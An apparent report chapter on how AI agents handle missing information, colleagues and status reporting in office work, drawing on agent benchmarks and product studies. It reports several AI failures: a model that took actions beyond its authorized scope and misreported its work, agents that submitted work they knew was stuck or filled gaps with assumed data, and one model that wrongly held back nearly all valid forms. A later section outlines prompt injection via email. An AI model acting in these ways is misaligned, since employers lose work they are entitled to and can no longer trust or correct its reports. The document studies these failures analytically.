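### Taking information out of a task

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps by removing information from tasks that agents could already do at least in part. The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests how well agents use software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real programs. A language model split each task's instructions into pieces and sorted the pieces into four kinds.

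| Kind of information | Instruction with a gap | What the agent can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary." | Who it is for and how long it should be |
| Constraint | "List top customers." | Whether revenue or number of orders counts |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset." | Which dataset, and where it is |
| Context | "Send the report to the team." | Which team, and whether to use email or chat |

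The model also rated how critical each piece was and how easily an agent could guess it, both from 0 to 1. Pu and colleagues prioritized removing the pieces with the highest criticality × (1 − guessability). They deleted one or two pieces per task and had agents attempt each altered task several times. They discarded any version that had become a different but complete task. For example, without the ages, a request for all users between 18 and 34 becomes a valid request for all users.

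This left 285 versions. In 121 of them, every attempt failed without the missing information. In 94 the outcome varied, and in 70 the agents reliably worked out what was missing. The table shows the results on MCP-Atlas, where a task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts passes.

| Model | Full instructions | Information missing | Missing, but the agent can ask | Gain per question |
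|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 15 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 16 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 17 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 15 points |

Removing the information cut success by about half, and letting agents ask a simulated user recovered between 43% and 67% of the loss. GPT-5.2 gained as much as any model, but it asked in 97% of attempts, so its gain per question (the rise in the success rate divided by the average number of questions per task) was lower. Counting the best of three attempts also favors guessing, because an agent gets three chances to guess right, while an employee who guesses the contract volume gets only one.

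Asking questions helped less when agents could find the answers themselves. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 scored 79% with information missing. It rarely asked questions when it could, and its score didn't improve. GPT-5.2 asked often, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. On TheAgentCompany, being able to ask raised scores by only four to seven points.

The 285 versions may be easier than real requests, because managers tend to write vague phrases such as "the file". In a separate comparison, replacing a detail with a vague phrase could be harder on an agent than deleting it. The agent often made a confident wrong assumption about what the phrase meant, while a deletion could make it clear that something was missing.

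Pu and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the user's availability to Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt described a user sitting and waiting for questions, the model asked 266 questions in 300 attempts. When it described a busy executive, the model asked 124, and the gain in partial scores from being able to ask fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points. A short note in the prompt can therefore more than halve interruptions, but it can also remove about a third of the benefit of asking.

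### When an answer comes too late

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 of the LHAW versions, turned off the agents' ability to ask, and supplied the missing fact at a fixed point in each run. Each point was a percentage of the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. If it needed 20, the 10% point came at the second action. The experiment covered four models and more than 6,000 runs. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

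| Benchmark and missing information | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
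| TheAgentCompany, goal | 20% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 29% | 23% | 21% | 25% | 21% | 21% | 19% |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through a run did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. Learning the goal at 30% lost three-quarters of the benefit, and learning it at 70% didn't help at all. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point is the first or second action. The agent should therefore check the goal before it starts.

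The other benchmarks don't show such a steep loss. On SWE-Bench Pro, an agent that learned the goal at 90% of the run still did much better than one that never learned it. Some of those tasks needed only one action, so early and late were the same moment, but an agent can also rewrite code. On TheAgentCompany, agents seldom succeeded even with full instructions, so timing could make little difference. The evidence for a steep loss therefore comes from 18 combinations of task and model on one benchmark. Gulati and colleagues also state that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but the clearest evidence for this in the table, for inputs on MCP-Atlas, amounts to about two cases out of 28.

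They explain the loss with an upper limit on what a late answer can be worth:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(0) is the value of having the answer at the start, V(t) is its value at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. The answer can't fix those actions, so it can improve only the rest. Suppose knowing the goal from the start raises success by 40 points. If three-quarters of the actions already depend on a guess about the goal, the answer can add at most 40 × 0.25, or 10 points, which is the gain measured on MCP-Atlas at 30% of the run. C should rise quickly when the goal is missing, because the goal shapes nearly everything an agent does, and more slowly when an input is missing, because that affects only the steps that use the data.

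The formula is too strict if read literally. If the first action depends on the goal, C is already 100% and the answer should be worthless, yet agents on MCP-Atlas lost almost nothing by learning the goal at the first or second action. The formula also assumes an agent can't undo anything. An agent can recalculate a price table it drafted on a wrong assumption, but it may not be able to take the table back after sending it to the carrier. The limit makes more sense if C is the share of the whole job that the agent has done on a guess and can't easily redo. An agent waiting for a reply can keep that share low by working on the parts that don't depend on the answer.

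Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks in which agents were free to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. The MCP-Atlas results suggest that this is late for questions about goals, though timing made no clear difference on TheAgentCompany. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, so asking more often didn't guarantee a better result.

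These rates also depend heavily on the setup. On tasks from the same benchmark, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. An employer can't assume a model will ask at its published rate in the employer's own harness.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Some gaps become visible only after the work has begun. The analyst may not know that she needs a minimum volume until she reaches that line of the form. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) includes three to five such gaps in each of 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database questions. One question was about "quick pit stops" but gave no time limit. Other instructions were ambiguous or contradicted each other. Human reviewers checked that an agent couldn't fill the gaps by searching or guessing. On the database tasks,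 Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the instructions.

A language model acted as the user and answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant. The benchmark combines the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

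An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%. Its combined score is 14.5%, so asking about everything leads to a low score.

| Model and type of task | Success with full information | Success when it has to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
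| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The collapse in success makes the agents' judgment look worse than it was, because an agent passes a task only if it resolves every gap. If Opus 4.6 has a 61% chance of resolving each gap in a database task with four gaps, its chance of resolving all four is 0.61^4, or about 14%. The benchmark counts the best of three attempts, which raises the chance to about 36%, close to the 39.3% that Trinh and colleagues measured. Missing one question in four is a serious fault in an employee, but most employees with that fault would still complete many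 of their tasks. In software repairs, though, no model resolved even half of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues think that agents know so much general programming practice that they fill gaps with common patterns, even where the project needs something else.

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and acted on wrong beliefs. Gemini 3.1 Pro often asked broad or poorly targeted questions about the databases. Opus 4.6 was better at noticing gaps but often did nothing about them. In 45% of one category of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. All four models date from early 2026 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

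### Noticing an error and submitting the form

In *Hard to Halt*, Nie, Chung and colleagues (2026) found a very large gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. They built a simulated insurer's website and 836 artificial patient records for requesting genetic tests, a task Arora and Liu later used to study onboarding. Some records had faults that should have stopped the agent from submitting the request. Gemini 3 Pro completed 95% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94%, but they almost never held back a faulty request. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash held back 17%, though it completed only 56% of the tasks.

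When Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the records outside the browser task, it identified 91% of the faults. Nie and colleagues conclude that working in the browser kept the model from stopping, since it could evidently reason about the records. But the model was also given a different request. A request to look for errors suggests that there may be some, while a request to submit a form suggests that the form is ready. Similarly, the web-searching agents in *BlindToChange* often failed to check a fact unless asked about it directly.

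OpenAI's benchmark *GeneBench Pro* also found a consistent gap between noticing an issue and acting on it in models that worked through 129 multi-step problems. An employer therefore learns little from asking an agent whether a form contains mistakes. It would be better to slip a faulty form into a batch of ordinary ones and check whether the agent stops.

### How often Claude Code stops

Data from real use look more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 500,000 interactive sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to figures from the study that the software company Cosmic published, the agent asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

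The rule p × L > c would predict this pattern, since complex tasks offer more chances for a wrong guess and a mistake can waste more work. But the pattern doesn't show that the questions were good. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect how often it stops. The users were also at their keyboards and could reply within seconds, whereas a remote employee may have to wait until the next day for an answer.

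The study also sorted the reasons why Claude Code stopped, using Claude itself to classify them.

| Reason for stopping | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Vague requests caused only about one in eight stops. Nearly a quarter happened because the agent lacked access or approval, which is a different problem from lacking information.

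### Missing permission

Suppose the agent has confirmed the yearly volume and is certain that the carrier's contract is good. It still can't sign, because only someone with the authority to commit the company can do that. The rule p × L > c doesn't cover this case, because it only compares the expected loss from a mistake with the burden of asking. The agent can often find a missing fact in a file or carefully infer it, but permission has to come from a person who can grant it or from a rule that such a person has already set.

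A company can enforce permission in software more easily than it can improve an agent's judgment. It can list the actions that need approval, most obviously irreversible ones, and have the harness block them until someone approves. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that outside customers had built on Claude, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 200-step project would include one or two on average, so approving them would take little work. The rate is probably higher in a job like the analyst's, because about half of the sample was software engineering and her work depends on emails to outsiders.

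Requiring approval for every action works less well. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from checking each step to watching for problems. Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action because they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer, though such rules would also hurt its own business.

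Agents can still exceed their permissions in ways that no list anticipates. In September 2026, OpenAI gave up plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model intended for ChatGPT and Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model fell short of its safety standard (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

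OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model because it did worse than its predecessor in two respects, according to a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI calls this a problem of "scope authorization." The model was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done. This dishonesty makes unauthorized actions more serious, because a manager can't reverse an action that the agent leaves out of its report.

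The same model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. The two changes may have a common cause, since an agent that carries on through every obstacle will finish more tasks and ignore more limits. OpenAI's public account doesn't establish this or give figures for how often the model overstepped.

### Why correcting one error can cause the other

An agent can ask too often or too rarely, and the easiest ways to reduce one error increase the other. Suppose an agent reaches 100 points where it could ask a question, and a question is worth asking at 20 of them. The agent estimates its uncertainty at each point and asks whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold. The numbers below are invented.

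| Agent | Needed questions asked (of 20) | Unneeded questions asked (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 18 | 40 |
| High threshold | 10 | 8 |
| Better sense of uncertainty | 18 | 8 |

If training penalizes every unneeded question, the agent can avoid the penalty by raising its threshold for asking. It then asks 32 fewer unneeded questions but also fails to ask eight more needed ones. Penalizing bad guesses leads it to ask more questions of both kinds. The agent can reduce both errors only by getting better at recognizing when it is uncertain, which is harder to learn than a general habit of asking more or less.

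Ordinary training probably encourages agents to guess. Suppose a task earns one point for a correct result and nothing otherwise, and nobody is available to answer questions. An agent that guesses with a 30% chance of success earns 0.3 points on average, while one that stops to ask earns nothing, so guessing is better at any chance of success above zero. If a wrong result loses a point, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and stopping is better. But if the penalty is too large, the agent does best to stop even when its work is fine.

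Agents have shown both errors on nearly the same work. Arora and Liu gave Gemini 3.5 Flash a harder version of the insurance task with the instructions that Nie and colleagues had used. It submitted only 6 of 180 requests and wrongly held back 38 of the 39 valid ones. Arora and Liu suspect that developers change how such models behave over time without announcing it. Nobody outside Google knows whether training against careless submission was responsible, but an employer that switched to the newer model to avoid faulty forms would have had almost no forms submitted. Two OpenAI models of the same generation also differed in AutoBuddy-Bench, where GPT-6.1 Sol often stopped to ask and GPT-6.1 Astra tended to proceed without asking.

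Trinh and colleagues tried to train against both errors. They rewarded Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, with 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Ignoring that final reward, a question with probability q of being relevant has an expected reward of 0.3q − 0.1(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 25%. Training on 120 tasks improved recall, precision and the success rate on new tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking about software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that the models learned to recognize gaps instead of just changing how often they asked.

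Every task in that training had at least three gaps, so the model could not learn that instructions can be complete. The reward also weighted all gaps equally, although a wrong date format costs a few dollars and a wrong contract volume costs thousands. To train an agent for the analyst's job, a developer would need to include complete requests and set the penalty for each wrong guess based on the damage it would do in that company.

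## Communicating with colleagues by chat and email

Once an agent decides a question is worth asking, it has to get an answer from someone who may be busy, and keep working while it waits.

### One request over three days

Suppose an agent is doing the operations analyst's job. The new carrier closes its timetable at 4 p.m. on Thursday, and before then it needs to know when its trucks can collect from the two northern depots, one large and one small.

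| Time | What happens | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9:00 | The carrier asks for the collection hours | Emails the depots' manager the question and the deadline, then works on the southern depots |
| Wednesday, 12:00 | The manager hasn't replied | Sends her deputy a one-line chat message |
| Wednesday, 15:00 | The deputy writes, "Mornings are fine" | Enters mornings as provisional and asks whether he means both depots |
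| Thursday, 8:30 | The manager answers Tuesday's email: "Afternoons only. I've had to suspend a loader at the large depot." | Writes to both: "So afternoons at the large depot and mornings at the small one?" |
| Thursday, 11:00 | The manager confirms | Sends the carrier the hours, tells the deputy and cancels its next reminder |

The session in which the agent sent Tuesday's email will be over by Wednesday. To follow up, the agent needs a stored record of whom it asked, where, what work depends on the answer and when to check again. From this record, it can see that only the northern part of the timetable has to wait. It also needs a timer to start a new session if the colleague doesn't reply.

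On Thursday the agent has two conflicting answers. If it accepted the latest reply, or the more senior person's, it would enter afternoons for both depots. But the manager's reason concerns only the large depot, so both replies could be right, and the agent has time to check.

The agent also has to choose who gets each message, by which channel, and in how much detail. Email suits the manager, who may need to look something up, while chat suits a deputy who is online and can answer in a few words. The carrier needs the hours but not the news about the loader. Agents sometimes left people out in AutoBuddy-Bench, even though Chen and colleagues made sure that the requests stated details such as the recipients.

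An agent can also fail to follow up with colleagues late in a long job. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that sent ten blank messages to simulated collaborators, all in the last seven days of a month of office work. The messages should have assigned a task, chased missing data and confirmed a critical correction, among other things. The agent may have been running out of space in its context window. An agent that checks only whether it sent a message would count all ten threads as handled.

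### Why misunderstandings cost more in text

*Grounding in Communication* (1991), by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, explains how people make sure they understand each other. Common ground is what people know or assume together, and know that they share. To add to it, one person presents something and the other gives evidence of having understood it. They continue until both believe they understand each other well enough for their present purpose.

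In a spoken conversation, this evidence arrives constantly, as a nod, an "uh-huh" or an answer that fits the question. The sender of an email gets none of it until the reply comes. Email does let the sender revise a message before sending it and the reader go back to it later. But if the deputy had said "Mornings are fine" on the phone, the agent could have asked "At both?" and had an answer in seconds. By email, the same question is still open the next morning. If the agent had already sent the timetable to the carrier, correcting the mistake would also have taken the carrier's time.

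Clark and Brennan argued that people try to keep their combined effort low, and that the best way to do this depends on the medium. In a slow medium, putting more work into the first message saves effort overall. The agent could have asked for the hours at each depot separately, which would have prevented the deputy's ambiguous answer. Its Thursday message suits email because it states what the agent has understood, so the manager can confirm it with one word.

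More detail isn't always better, though, because a colleague has to read it. A language model can write five paragraphs almost as easily as one, so an agent that considers only its own effort will write too much.

Short signals such as emoji reactions can be ambiguous. Qadri and colleagues studied Team Agent, an agent developed at Google that could respond to messages with emojis. People in the teams used emoji reactions to show that they had seen a message or were dealing with it. When the agent reacted mid-conversation, they had to work out whether its emojis meant anything. An agent has the same difficulty with a thumbs-up from the deputy, who may mean "yes, both depots" or only "I've seen this."

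### How agents join a conversation

To handle the request to the depots, an agent must be triggered both by incoming messages, so that it can respond quickly, and by a timer, so that it notices when a reply is missing.

Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched for Slack in June 2026, combines them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), one Claude serves everyone in a channel. When someone tags it with a request, it works in the background and posts the result in the same thread. It can schedule tasks for itself over hours or days. In an optional "ambient" mode, it also offers information without being asked and follows up on unresolved threads that have gone quiet.

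Each thread has its own session, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*. Anyone in the channel can redirect the work by replying in the thread, for example with "Include last week's quotes too." When replies stop for a while, the session's temporary cloud workspace disappears, and a new reply starts another. The agent keeps the conversation and the channel's memory but loses any files that existed only in the old workspace.

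Some of these details can reduce the common ground between Claude and its colleagues. If someone tags Claude partway through a long thread, it receives at most 50 messages, starting with the oldest, so it can miss the latest ones, where people may have corrected earlier mistakes. Editing a message doesn't change what Claude has already received, so the channel may show one instruction while Claude follows another. Claude updates a checklist during long tasks, but Slack sends no notification when a message changes, so colleagues may think Claude has stopped.

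Anthropic has also changed how Claude decides whether to join a conversation uninvited. At first, a small program made a yes-or-no decision about each message separately. Since August, Claude has read messages in the context of the whole channel. It can reply, start a longer piece of work, pass the message to work already in progress, or stay silent. In one example, an engineer posts a theory about a bug and another posts evidence for it. Neither asks for anything, but together their messages show there is something to investigate. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) reports that Claude became roughly 30% better at judging when to respond. Without the underlying error rates, we can't tell how often Claude still interrupts for no good reason.

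### Whose account the agent uses

In a channel, Claude Tag has its own accounts for Slack and other software. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* gives two reasons: the agent may act long after the person who made a request has logged off, and when several people direct it at once, it isn't obvious whose permissions should apply. Separate accounts also let a company see in its records what the agent did and remove all its access at once.

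This arrangement lets people see things through Claude that they couldn't open themselves. If administrators give a channel's Claude access to a code repository, anyone in the channel can ask it to read the code. Administrators may have to limit Claude's access to what the channel's least-privileged member should see. In direct messages, Claude uses the person's own accounts instead. A guide to the product, *Claude Tag*, says people have also been able to use their personal connections for requests in a channel since September.

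Grok Bot, a rival from August 2026, is closer to a personal staff. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), a user's bots share a computer in the cloud and sign in to the tools the user already has. The user messages them in an app. The bots can also message one another and divide up work in a group chat, and they bring in the user when they need a decision. They can run on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a new email, as i-SCOOP's *What is Grok Bot* describes.

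This approach takes less preparation, because the bots can use websites and programs that have no special connection for agents. But if a bot writes from the analyst's email account, the depot manager may not know whether she is writing to the analyst or the bot. She might assume, for example, that the analyst has read her remark about the suspended loader.

Claude Tag has its own identity, which is clearer to colleagues but restricts contact with outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, it doesn't work in Slack channels shared with another company and is off by default in channels that include guests. Claude Tag could collect the hours from the depots, but it would need another way to contact the carrier.

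### Simulated colleagues

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of whether agents can work with colleagues. It simulates a software company, which some of the experiments on asking questions later used. Language models play the employees, each with a name, a role, responsibilities and projects, and agents message them through a chat program. The instructions for the 175 tasks are meant to be clear enough that a human employee wouldn't have to go back to whoever assigned the work, but might have to ask coworkers for information.

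The best model in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. Most models did badly on tasks that involved the chat program, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the models still lacked communication skills. In one task, an agent sensibly asked a colleague named Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, who worked on the frontend team, but the agent never contacted her and considered the task finished.

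Another agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to ask, so it gave a different user that person's name. It still had no way to get the information from the right person.

The low scores on chat tasks partly reflect agents' trouble operating the chat program, not just their social skill. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gives examples from the same simulated company in which agents gave up on sending a message because they couldn't navigate the screen. Current agents are much better at navigating screens.

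The simulated colleagues are also easier to talk to than real ones in some ways. Hua and Lian point out that each task creates or resets its own environment, so one task doesn't affect the next. An agent can pester a colleague with ten questions in one task, and the colleague will be just as helpful in the next.

Agents have improved considerably at office tasks since Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) repeated a test of tasks such as managing email and scheduling meetings. The best agent of 2024 completed 43% of the tasks, and the completion rate has since roughly doubled on a corrected version of the test. The cost of reaching a given completion rate has fallen a hundredfold. But after sending the right email, an agent may still have to carry on the exchange for three days.

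### When messages arrive during the work

In many tests, nothing happens until the agent acts. Vending-Bench, for example, reports all new customer purchases to the agent in one batch each simulated morning. Gaia2, which Meta researchers introduced in *ARE* (2025), lets events happen while the agent is working. Its 1,120 scenarios take place on a simulated phone with email, chat, a calendar and other apps (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, *Gaia2*, 2026).

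In one scenario, the agent has to message the colleagues its user is meeting that day and ask who will order the cab. If nobody answers within three minutes, it has to order the cab itself. In another, the user plans to view a property with a friend, and the agent has to change the calendar if the friend suggests a different time. The clock keeps running while the model thinks. A program checks whether the agent made the right changes in a valid order and on time. The agent doesn't lose credit for extra reading.

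| Model | Carrying out instructions | Handling ambiguity | Adapting to changes | Meeting time limits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 31.9% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5, low | 52.7% | 39.6% | 30.2% | 2.3% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5, high | 69.2% | 51.9% | 40.4% | 0.0% | 42.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.9% | 24.2% | 38.1% | 8.1% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 18.1% | 17.5% | 7.3% | 25.8% |

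The overall score also includes searching, coping with errors and distractions, and working with other agents. More thinking raised GPT-5's scores in every category in the table except time limits, where it lowered the score to zero. To see how much of this was due to slowness, Froger and colleagues repeated the timed tasks without counting the time the models took to generate their answers. GPT-5's score at its highest setting rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Sonnet 4's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

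Slowness therefore caused both models to fail many tasks, but each still failed most tasks when thinking took no time. For email, these remaining failures matter more than slowness. A few minutes of thought make no difference when the reply will come tomorrow, but the agent still has to remember what it is waiting for and act when the deadline arrives.

The harness contributed to the problem. It shows the agent new notifications only between model responses, so if a colleague writes "Wait, don't send that" while the model is composing a message, the model won't see it until it finishes responding. The harness also runs one action at a time, although some scenarios call for several at once. One remedy is to respond quickly to routine matters and save longer thought for harder ones. Claude Tag now does something similar by acknowledging a request within seconds, then taking as long as it needs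 to do the work.

Scores on Gaia2 rose only slightly during the rest of 2025. In December, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 43.7%, according to Wizwand's *General AI Assistant tasks on GAIA 2*. The leading agents of late 2026 are several generations newer and would probably score much higher.

### Honest status reports

Colleagues who can't watch an agent work depend on what it tells them. On Wednesday evening, the agent in the depot example could report that the timetable is finished, since every row has an entry. A more useful report would let colleagues know not to send the timetable yet: "The southern depots are done. The northern hours are provisional, and I'm waiting for the manager to confirm them. I'll ask again at nine."

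In *MIRAGE-Bench*, two agents responded very differently to the same kind of obstacle. One couldn't operate the chat program, so it filled in a project plan with salaries it had assumed for typical roles. The other finished a presentation but couldn't send it to a colleague, so it told the user where the file was saved and asked them to send it. The benchmark classifies the second response as giving up too early, but the user knows exactly what remains to be done. Someone who received the project plan might well use the assumed salaries in a budget.

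An agent may also leave things out without knowing it. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes an employee who asked Claude for every product problem that large customers had reported in the previous week. Claude listed 23 open problems and 14 resolved ones. When she asked it to check its work, it found 15 more. If those were all real and distinct, the first report had missed at least 29% of the problems, and she could not have known this from the list of 37.

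In another of Todorova's cases, an employee asked Claude whether everything in a draft for customers was correct. Claude separated the claims it had verified against public documents from its own wording, which it suggested a product manager should approve. The employee then knew which parts still needed review. Anthropic chose these cases to promote its product, so they don't show how often Claude reports this well. In both cases, Claude checked its work only after someone asked it to. An employer could include that request in the agent's standing instructions.

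A company can also compare a report with what the agent did. Claude Tag links each result to a record of the session, including every tool the agent used. Someone who opens the record would see if the agent never sent a message it claims to have sent. Few managers will do that for every task, so checking a sample of reports may be more realistic.

### Private information and planted instructions

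Suppose a depot manager's email contains the collection hours and a confidential fact about an employee. If the agent forwards the email to the carrier or pastes it into a project channel, it discloses both. The agent should instead write a new message that contains only the hours.

Software permissions can prevent some disclosures. Claude Tag keeps what it learns in a private channel in that channel's memory, but makes what it learns in a public channel available throughout the company's Slack workspace. However, an agent that is allowed to read something doesn't necessarily have permission to share it. A participant in Qadri and colleagues' study had stored an unfinished poster in a team folder. When a teammate asked how it was going, the participant replied that she was looking forward to showing it to everyone, and Team Agent posted the link.

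Stricter barriers can make the agent less useful. Team Agent's developers prevented it from using anything in group chats that it had learned in private conversations. Some participants found this limiting, because a good project manager often acts on things people have said in confidence without repeating them. Suppose the depot manager tells the agent privately about the suspension. The agent should avoid scheduling morning collections at the large depot, but not explain why in the project channel. It can't plan around the suspension if a barrier blocks that fact entirely. One participant said that engineers themselves sometimes couldn't tell what they should share widely. A fixed rule is therefore unlikely to get every case right.

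Incoming messages are also a security risk. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions for the agent in an email or an attached document, for example asking it to send back confidential files. This can work because the model reads the outsider's text in the same context window as its legitimate instructions and may fail to tell the two apart. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) notes that earlier research has shown such attacks stealing login details and spreading from one agent to another.

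An agent that handles a company's email can't avoid reading messages from strangers. The company can limit the damage a malicious message could cause by giving the agent access only to what the job requires and by requiring approval before it sends sensitive data or makes payments. If a supplier's email announces a new bank account, the agent should confirm the change through contact details the company already has, as a careful employee would.

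### Effects on human teammates

Most research on people working with AI "teammates" has used short laboratory sessions, often with groups of strangers. Qadri and colleagues instead studied more than 20 real teams that used Team Agent over five months, during which it wrote over 11,000 responses. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams. They deliberately chose some people who liked the agent and some who didn't, so the interviews show what can happen but not how often.

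The agent did help some people. One called it a "lifesaver." Another had posted a design document that got lost in the chat. A month later, the agent found the document while answering a technical lead's question, and the lead approved it. The agent also persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move their discussion elsewhere.

But it also created work. It mistook differences between successive versions of a document for contradictions and left a long series of comments. The next morning, developers received notifications for all of them and had to stop work to investigate. It tagged a vice president in 16 separate bug reports. When two colleagues were having a useful debate, it suggested a meeting that neither of them wanted, and one of them had to decline it.

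Several people also felt watched. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* had anticipated such concerns about an agent that follows workplace conversations. Team Agent collected and stored data much as the company's other software did, but it also took part in conversations and sometimes privately criticized people's tone. One participant felt a need to be "super positive all the time." Others moved sensitive discussions, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent. Criticizing people's tone was a design choice, and another agent could be built not to do it. But if people avoid an agent for any reason, it loses access to informal conversations that could teach it how the company works.

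Participants who felt they had a say in adopting the agent were more willing to experiment and forgive its errors, while one who felt that it had been "thrust upon us" resented its initiative. Several wanted it to earn its independence, as a new hire does, by starting with easy tasks. This is harder with an agent because its abilities are more uneven than a person's. It could be excellent at finding bugs and still misjudge a conversation, so a team would have to decide separately how far to trust it with each kind of work.

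The agent could even make it harder for people to get help from one another. One participant described a "bystander effect" in group chats. When someone asked for help and the agent responded without solving the problem, colleagues assumed it was being handled and said nothing. Anthropic grades Claude Tag's decisions to speak partly on whether a person would be better placed to respond, which might reduce this problem. An agent that can't solve a problem can also say so. If a driver writes that nobody is at the large depot to unload a truck, the agent should reply that it can't help and tag the deputy, because a thumbs-up might leave the driver waiting.

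## Trials in which agents were given whole jobs

Tests of a single capability don't show how capabilities depend on one another. For example, an agent may write a sensible rule for its staff and then forget that the rule exists. Since 2025, several organizations and one journalist have given agents whole jobs, with real money, customers or colleagues. Most of the jobs involve running a small business, which isn't typical remote work but requires nearly everything the operations analyst did in her week.

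### The shop in Anthropic's office

Andon Labs, the start-up behind the Vending-Bench simulation, also tests agents in real shops. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 trial in which the two companies put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, had to make a profit by stocking products people wanted. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices, send emails and talk to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves at its request and also played the wholesalers without telling Claudius.

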